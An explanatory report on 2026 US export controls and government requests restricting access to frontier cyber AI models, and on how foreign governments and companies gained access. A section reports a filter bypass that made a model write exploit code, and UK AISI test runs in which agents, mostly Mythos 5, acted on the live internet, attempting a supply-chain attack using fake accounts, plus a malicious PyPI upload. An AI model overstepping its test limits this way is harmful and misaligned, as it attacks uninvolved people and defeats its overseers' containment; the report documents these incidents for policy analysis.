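If the rule were applied to an AI model, it could cover every question the engineer types into the model from her desk in Seattle. Her employer would have to know the nationality of everyone who uses the model. Another law firm's guidance, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned companies to also check for indirect use, such as a sales or programming tool that automatically passes a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

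### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, found a way around Fable 5's filters. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

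The two sides disagree about what happened next. The administration says Anthropic did not take the concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

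At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an account of the episode by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

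Lutnick had not banned Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The worldwide shutdown was Anthropic's way of complying, though the deadline left it little choice.

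The older models remained available. Lutnick's letter did not mention Mythos Preview, and Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that some of Project Glasswing's roughly 200 members could still use it. One member, the industrial security firm Dragos, confirmed that it still had access. Members that kept access missed only the upgrade to a newer model, whereas the EU agency ENISA lost its invitation.

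Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. He gave Anthropic no details of the evidence. Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws.

Anthropic argued that the bypass had revealed very little. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), it reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic added that no developer can make filters that never fail, so a government that recalled a model over one narrow bypass would have to stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe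 releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

If Anthropic's tests are right, China already had this capability, so the ban could not have kept it from China. The tests do not show whether somebody would soon have found a wider bypass, though Anthropic expects that to happen eventually. The bypass is also a poor explanation for the ban on Mythos 5, because that model's users had passed Anthropic's vetting and already had it without those filters. The risk with Mythos 5 was that an approved customer might share its access or have it stolen.

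Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list. Bove put their number at more than 100, all of them US companies or federal agencies. The permission also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at an American bank on the list, but not at a French bank. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

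Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often, so the settlement made the models somewhat less useful to users in every country.

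| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | What kept foreign organisations from Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners | Anthropic's choice of partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | The licence requirement |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 US companies and agencies | The licence requirement |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | The approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion | Anthropic's talks with the US government |

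The last row is the most important for foreign governments. As of 30 June, the law no longer prevented Glasswing partners in Europe or Asia from getting Mythos 5. But Anthropic wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the US government on expanding access to other American and international partners. An update on 1 July announced that access to both models was restored, but did not say which foreign partners had Mythos 5.

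### Whether using a model counts as an export

The directive's legal basis was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

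Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in the world, so it applied equally to a Canadian lawyer, a Japanese ministry and a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that worry to justify such a broad restriction.

A more basic problem is that foreign customers only exchange text with Anthropic's servers and never receive the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this may not be an export at all, because a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a user sees neither the model's weights nor its code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that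 in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Companies have relied on those opinions since.

The Commerce Department could reply that a model's answers give away some of the model itself. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard essay counters this reply with the example of object code, the form in which companies distribute software, which computers can run but people can hardly read. The deemed-export rule exempts object code even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make sharing a chatbot's answers a controlled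 release.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another route, in which an individual answer from a model might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That could justify restricting some answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted whole models and did not identify any such item. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power now.

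Four House members from both parties raised some of these objections with Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the legally required consultation process for emerging technologies, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

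These arguments might succeed in court, but they did not protect foreign users in June. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but obeyed it the same evening. A company facing criminal penalties will usually comply before challenging an order, and a hospital abroad that depends on the model cannot wait for a judgment. The government could also write a narrower letter next time. A licence requirement for named organisations with links to Chinese military intelligence would fit section 744.22 much better, although it would still be unclear whether remote use is an export.

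### GPT-5.6: a request without an order

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An Axios source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick had also spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June because he wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

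OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout. On 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI selected participants by sending names to the government, which gave feedback on them. OpenAI called this a short-term step and objected to making it the "long-term default".

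On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had run further tests on the model, and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

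The official was right about the law. No rule obliged OpenAI to wait, and the June executive order rules out a mandatory licence. But the Commerce Department had just forced OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, to take its best models off the market, and OpenAI could expect similar treatment if it refused to wait. Fear of this was probably not the only reason OpenAI waited, since Axios' source said the company was already working with the government on this release before the action against Anthropic.

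The wait lasted only 13 days, from the preview to the public launch, and applied to nearly all American companies as well as foreign ones. But a request can be harder for an outsider to deal with than a formal control. Under the June directive, Anthropic could apply for a licence to supply a particular foreign customer. A foreign bank that wanted GPT-5.6 during the preview had no licence to apply for, no published criteria to meet and no decision to appeal. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, complained that it had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

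### The August framework

The framework that the executive order called for could have addressed some of these complaints. Reports in early July, which *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (The News International, 2026) attributed to the Financial Times, suggested that it would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could have access. The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

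White House staff went over the framework with selected companies. People briefed on those meetings told Axios' *Scoop* that a covered frontier model must be closed, meaning that its developer does not publish the weights, and must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They knew of no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the model would sit in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Several officials would take part in the review, so no single office would control it. The government encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

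The framework excludes open models, which makes some practical sense because a government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. This leaves closed models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber, the kind for which foreign governments depend most on American companies.

After the briefings, it was still unclear whether those governments could be trusted partners. For *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, Axios asked the European Union, which declined to comment, and Britain, which did not respond. The White House also declined to comment. An allied government could not work out from public documents whether to apply to the developer, lobby Washington or give up on early access.

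In September, more than 25 American organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, which have seen the rules, over smaller and open-source developers, which mostly have not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Foreign governments are in a similar position to the smaller developers. The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

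There is a reasonable case for keeping the government's test of cyber capability secret. If the test were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and adversaries would learn which abilities worry American officials most. These reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing partners, because the White House could announce whether allied governments are eligible without revealing anything about the test.

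### What has governed foreign access since August

No public rule specifically requires a licence for foreign users of Claude or GPT models. Commerce withdrew its only known requirement of this kind on 30 June, and the latest change to the published regulations, in November, did not restore it. BIS sends its letters privately, so a narrower restriction on particular customers could exist without the public knowing, though a ban as wide as the one in June would be hard to hide.

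The November rule instead restricts remote access to computer chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule avoids the legal difficulty of June because it licenses shipments of physical chips. It also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. A Brazilian bank can still send questions to a model in the United States, but a Brazilian company may need a US licence to get the chips for a large data centre for its own models.

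The same rule removed the category for AI model weights from the control list. The Biden administration had created the category in a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. The published list therefore contains less about AI models than before, and the government's legal power over them depends on general provisions and individual letters. Lutnick can send another letter whenever he thinks the risk has changed, and foreign customers might again have only hours of warning.

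Informal influence has more effect from day to day. Anthropic has promised the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and a chance to test those models' safeguards before broad release. Officials can raise concerns about a foreign applicant in the joint reviews for Anthropic's highest access tier without using legal power. They can also help choose who gets a covered model early under the August framework, if the developer takes part.

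The developers make the remaining decisions about foreign access. The published rules for Anthropic's two lower tiers do not mention a government review, and OpenAI set its own conditions for Daybreak. When either company turns down a foreign applicant, the reason may be the applicant's weak security, the laws of its country, a shortage of reviewers or a private request from US officials. The applicant can't tell which unless the company explains. A foreign government that suspects American officials of blocking it has little legal basis for a lawsuit, because the executive order states that it creates no enforceable right against the United States.

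## How have governments outside the United States obtained access?

Britain tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Japan received the model on 2 June, after its finance minister negotiated with the US Treasury. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had no working access to a Mythos model until about September, although OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release. All three are long-standing partners of the United States, so partnership alone cannot explain why they got access to Mythos at different times.

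Testers such as AISI get access to a model to measure what it can do, while defenders, such as a finance ministry or a military network agency, get access to look for flaws in their own systems.

### Britain's testing institute

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and the leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release ever since. Developers get a skilled outside examination of their models, and British officials learn what attackers may soon be able to do. This arrangement was already in place when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI published its evaluation of the model the same month.

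British departments have also used such models defensively, on their own systems. In June, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that departments had found more than 400 flaws by trying out frontier models in hackathons, which are short, intensive group sessions. The hackathons included parts of government that never take part in AISI's tests.

AISI had Mythos 5 by 25 July at the latest, because on that day one of its tests began to go wrong.

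### The test that reached real people

When AISI tests models, it disables some safety filters and gives the models access to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report*. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) went outside the exercise and acted against people and organisations unconnected to it.

AISI had run the evaluation 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, according to AISI figures that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

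In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in a component that other programs use, so that victims install it themselves. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, harmed nobody, according to AISI's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

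AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation to find out why it had happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other developers' models.

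The incident revealed a risk to governments seeking such a model that developers' vetting does not cover. Vetting is meant to establish that a customer is honest and can protect the model from theft. AISI met both conditions, but a model it was using still attacked an unrelated third party. Users also have to contain the model, for instance by running it on a network it cannot leave and having people monitor what it does. AISI (2026) has since strengthened its monitoring and the isolation of its test environments.

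Anthropic has made comparable mistakes. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* recounts the company's 9 September disclosure that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. If the developer and the most experienced government tester both made such mistakes, a ministry with a small security team could easily do the same. The danger is much smaller for a ministry that only has the model read source code on a closed system, as in much of the defensive work described below.

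### Britain loses its place in the queue

In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company had never before bypassed the institute. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of US organisations" and promised to work with the US government on widening access. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to AISI's July findings that the previous version had attacked an uninvolved third party.

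A likelier explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises both accounts. The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model.

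The last part of that statement is hard to reconcile with Jones's report that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra the week OpenAI released it. Either the US government had already finished its own review of Astra, or it applied the policy less evenly than the official suggested.

The restriction was brief. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. The Straits Times ran the Reuters version of the story as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had received no immediate response from Trump's representatives or either company. Later events fit the report, since AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November before OpenAI published the model's system card. On 6 October Anthropic had also opened applications for Mythos 5.1 under rules that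 do not exclude foreigners, so Washington may have relaxed its position on AISI's early access and on foreign access to Mythos at about the same time.

Britain never had a legal right to early testing. A request from one White House office was enough to interrupt a nearly three-year-old arrangement, and Britain regained access when the White House changed its position.

### Japan: an agreement between finance ministries

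Japan arranged access through the US Treasury. The country's three largest banks learned around 12 May, during Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's visit to Tokyo, that they would get Mythos Preview in about two weeks. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*, citing a Reuters source, named them as Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui. No Japanese company had the model at that point.

Satsuki Katayama, Japan's minister of finance and financial services, confirmed the arrangement at a press conference on 2 June, soon after Anthropic announced its second Glasswing group. According to the provisional translation in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), she said that Japan and the US Treasury had settled the matter some time earlier and that the arrangement covered "the Government of Japan as well as some Japanese financial institutions".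 She added that Bessent had spoken of about two weeks and that it had taken three, but she considered the promise largely kept.

Katayama declined to say whether the three megabanks were among the institutions, because each bank would have its own contract with Anthropic. The Japanese government had paid nothing and was staying out of those contracts. Yet she described Anthropic as private "at least in principle" and added that the government was "taking a leading role". Such remarks are unusual from a finance minister discussing a software purchase, and they suggest that Japan saw Washington's agreement as the one that mattered.

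Katayama understood that Japan could now use the model, but had no details of when testing would begin. She pointed out that few companies besides Microsoft or Apple could do all the testing with their own staff. Japanese banks did not write all of their own code, so the suppliers that build their systems would have to take part in the testing. She considered this the more important point. Many Japanese institutions also run their systems on their own premises rather than in the cloud, which she thought might lead them to develop distinctive defences.

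Glasswing participants, including the banks, look for flaws in their own systems and draft repairs, and they face limits on disclosing what the model produces. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that they may use the model only for defence.

Katayama also set up a 36-member public-private working group on the risks from such models. Its members include the major banks, the Bank of Japan and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Mizuho's chief information security officer chairs it. Its tasks are to identify weaknesses, put defences in place and write contingency plans. The group could become a way to warn banks that do not have the model, although the limits on disclosure may stop the megabanks from passing on the most useful details.

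Katayama said finance came first because banks depend on cross-border transactions and criminals mostly want money. Her government had also named other critical sectors in the talks, but she left the details to Matsumoto, the cybersecurity minister.

Japan used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had already given it GPT-5.5, and work with that model was under way by 2 June. Having a second supplier mattered ten days later, when the US export directive blocked Japan's upgrade from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

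### The European Union: five months of negotiation

The EU asked for access as soon as Anthropic announced Mythos in April, but made no progress for weeks. Eurozone finance ministers raised the matter in May, when no EU government had the model and the White House was reportedly blocking any additions to the partner list. European governments complained about the arrangement with Japan because the news had come from the US Treasury secretary.

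Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, to ask that ENISA get access. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the Commission's AI Office, told the hearing that her staff had held talks with Anthropic but had not obtained the model.

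On 11 May Politico reported that George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, had written to the Commission to offer the company's latest cyber model. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the company was also starting to contact member states. Osborne spoke of helping to defend Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure. The offer was good publicity for OpenAI while its rival was refusing, but OpenAI also followed it up.

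Some people in Brussels did not think the wait was dangerous. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, told the same hearing that companies were already successfully repairing their software with weaker AI models. He expected a few painful years but a better outcome in the end. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, wanted governments to proceed with basic security measures that don't require a frontier model. Both points have merit, but AISI had already measured a large gap between Mythos Preview and earlier models, so companies using weaker models will miss some flaws that Mythos Preview could find.

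Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to negotiate. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported the offer on 1 June. It was an invitation, though several outlets described it as the EU gaining access. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that Anthropic and the Commission were still arguing over the conditions, including how much access the American company would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

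The EU had reason to hesitate, because using Mythos would reveal weaknesses in EU systems to an American company. Anthropic wanted assurance that nobody would steal or misuse the access. A source told Pisonero Hernández (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*) that the priority was a framework for "secure access" on the European side. ENISA stressed that nothing was confirmed.

ENISA was still negotiating when the US export directive arrived on 12 June, so it did not have the Mythos Preview access that some earlier members kept. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the order cut the agency off. Two weeks later, the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026).

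The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, but ENISA waited another ten weeks. During that time, the EU gained the legal power on 2 August to demand access to such models, and ENISA received GPT-5.6-Cyber from OpenAI.

On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also given the agency GPT-6 Astra, which it had released only on 3 September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, so the EU received the previous version, and the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) is slightly inaccurate.

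Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of Mythos ENISA tested. Safeguards differ between versions and change test results, so outsiders cannot compare ENISA's findings with AISI's until ENISA or Anthropic publishes the configuration.

By November, ENISA had used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and fixes are available for all four. ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles cyberattacks on EU institutions, also used several frontier models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84, according to Zorz's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). The review covered source code but not running applications, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026).

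### NATO and the national agencies of Europe

In June, NATO and other organisations confirmed that they would join Glasswing. On 17 November, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks, was giving NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber models through Daybreak.

By the time of the announcement, NATO had already used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, counting both input and output. That is enough to read about 30,000 programs of a million lines each once, or far fewer programs many times. At the list price of GPT-6 Cyber, this usage would cost at least $6 million a month. Neither side has published what NATO pays, and it may well pay less or use cheaper models. The agency's general manager, Dylan Browne, said the experience would help it to "optimise costs, evaluate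 competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions".

NATO has also practised with the models at Crossed Swords, an exercise held in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November. Participants built AI agents for cyber operations and tested them under human supervision. OpenAI helped the participants, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). Building and testing agents goes further than reading source code, and is closer to the work in which AISI's agents escaped.

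In the same announcement, OpenAI said that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and national agencies in Germany and Poland have access. It also said that Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. OpenAI did not say when each one gained access, so how long they waited cannot be calculated.

The clearest result comes from Poland, where the national incident-response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Polish researchers directed the work and checked each finding on real devices. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stop the attacks it had observed. Any customer who installs the fixes benefits, including those in countries whose governments have no access to these models.

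### The other Five Eyes countries and South Korea

Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI approached its members early. In April, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported that the company was starting to brief them so that they could pass its vetting and sign up for GPT-5.4-Cyber, its restricted model at the time.

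That report establishes that access was offered, but not whether Canada, Australia or New Zealand accepted it, or what they did with the model if they did. In June, Katayama referred to an "earlier disclosure concerning access for the Five Eyes" as one of the complications on the American side, which suggests that Washington gave the partnership some special standing. Canada took the subject seriously, and its finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said Mythos deserved the attention of every finance minister. Intelligence agencies seldom announce which tools they use, so these three countries may have had more access than is publicly known.

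South Korea joined Glasswing with the June group. CPO Magazine listed the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body, among those that had confirmed their participation, along with the electronics maker Samsung and the telecoms company SK Telecom. As in Japan, a public agency and large private companies joined at the same time, but there is no report of a Korean agreement with the US Treasury.

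### India and governments without a known arrangement

Anthropic's June group came from more than 15 countries, but the company did not publish a full list at the time, so some members may be Indian, Brazilian or Kenyan. India is the largest country whose participation is unclear. No Indian ministry or agency is among the participants named so far in Glasswing or Daybreak.

Governments without an invitation could apply to OpenAI from the spring, but they could not apply for a Mythos-class model until Anthropic began taking applications on 6 October. A ministry in Nairobi would go through the same application as one in Madrid, but it is less likely to have a finance minister raise its case with the US Treasury, and it may find it harder to meet the requirements for background checks, managed devices and certified staff.

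China and Russia have no realistic way to get access to the restricted models, given the purpose of the June directive and because Anthropic is wary of governments that can compel an applicant to hand over its access. This excludes their hospitals and water companies as well as their intelligence agencies.

### How long each government waited

The length of a delay depends on the starting date. Counting from the 7 April announcement measures how long a government went without any Mythos model after the public learned what Mythos could do. Counting from the launch of a particular version is fairer to the developer, which could not have supplied that version sooner. The table gives the starting date for each case.

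| Government or agency | Model | Count starts | Access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AISI (testing) | Mythos Preview | 7 April, announcement | In April | At most 23 days |
| Japan | GPT-5.5 | About 23 April, release | By 2 June | At most about 40 days |
| Japan | Mythos Preview | 7 April, announcement | 2 June | 56 days |
| UK, AISI (testing) | Mythos 5 | 9 June, launch | By 25 July | At most 46 days |
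| EU, ENISA | Mythos 5 | 9 June, launch | By 10 September | 93 days |
| EU, ENISA | Any Mythos model | 7 April, announcement | By 10 September | 156 days |
| UK, AISI (testing) | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, release | Same week | A few days at most |
| EU, ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, release | By 10 September | About a week |
| UK, AISI (testing) | Mythos 5.1 | About 1 September, release | Not by 25 September | More than three weeks |
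| Uninvited governments | Any Mythos model | 7 April, announcement | Applications from 6 October | 182 days, plus the review |

ENISA's figures run to the day the Commission confirmed access, though the agency may have received the models slightly earlier. Japan's 56 days end on the day the minister announced access, before the banks had begun work. NATO and South Korea are not included because their confirmations in June do not show when either could first use Mythos.

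### What explains the differences

ENISA waited about a week for OpenAI's newest model and three months for Anthropic's. This is the best comparison because the agency, its staff and its standing with Washington were the same in both cases, which suggests that the developers accounted for the difference. OpenAI had offered the EU a model in May and had supplied another since, so the contracts and security arrangements were probably in place by September, whereas Anthropic was starting from a disputed invitation.

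The comparison is imperfect because the US export directive applied only to Anthropic. The directive directly accounts for 18 of the 93 days that ENISA waited for Mythos 5. For the 72 days after it ended, the law no longer barred access, but Anthropic was still consulting the US government about international partners. The public record does not show how much of that time was spent on these consultations and how much on the EU's own terms.

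Institutional capacity can speed up access when the other parties want the arrangement. Britain's AISI was running Mythos 5 at least 47 days before the Commission confirmed that ENISA had it. AISI had its own test ranges, specialist staff and nearly three years of dealings with Anthropic. The EU's AI Office began enforcing the new rules in August with 36 people, and ENISA is not a large agency either. But AISI was just as capable in September, when the White House objected and AISI did not get Mythos 5.1.

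Every foreign government or agency confirmed to have access is on friendly terms with the United States, so friendly relations are probably a requirement. Among friendly governments, the closeness of the alliance does not predict which gets access first. Most EU countries belong to NATO, yet the EU waited far longer than Japan. Ukraine uses OpenAI's models even though it has no defence treaty with the United States.

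American approval best explains the sudden changes in access. Japan's access followed an agreement with the US Treasury. ENISA lost its invitation because of a Commerce Department order, and AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 coincided with a White House policy of testing new models first. These cases mostly concern Anthropic. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to AISI and ENISA within days of its release, so either US officials had cleared it quickly or OpenAI did not need their approval.

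European pressure may also have helped. ENISA got Mythos 5 within 39 days of the Commission gaining the power to demand such models, after months of letters from parliamentarians. The Commission has not said whether the letters or the new power influenced Anthropic. The timing is consistent with European pressure, but equally consistent with the American government gradually loosening its control after June.

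## Which companies have access, and which do not?

The first companies to get Claude Mythos Preview were large, American and mostly in technology. Of the eleven launch partners in April 2026, only JPMorganChase was a bank, and none ran a power grid, a water system or a hospital. In June, Anthropic admitted a second group from more than 15 countries, filling some of these gaps.

Outsiders cannot check the exact distribution, because Anthropic named neither the new partners nor their countries, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. A source gave the Financial Times a partial list of 14 countries friendly to the United States, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea,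 Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All except India are rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Anthropic itself counted more than 14 countries, so there may also have been partners in countries missing from the list, such as Britain or Brazil.

One company's membership also does little for other companies in the same country. France and Germany are both on the list, but in July Reuters described euro-area banks as still excluded from Mythos.

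### Banks with the model and banks with a promise

Banking is the best-documented case, because bank executives, supervisors and finance ministers have discussed access publicly. In April, JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic had named as a user. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026), a Reuters story, cited an unnamed source who said Bank of America had belonged to Glasswing from the start and was testing the model. In another version of the story, Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain added that other US banks had since said they also had access. Goldman Sachs's chief executive, David Solomon, confirmed that his bank had Mythos, according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*.

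Being American did not guarantee a smaller bank access. On 1 May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that "banks of all sizes" had expressed concern about access (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*).

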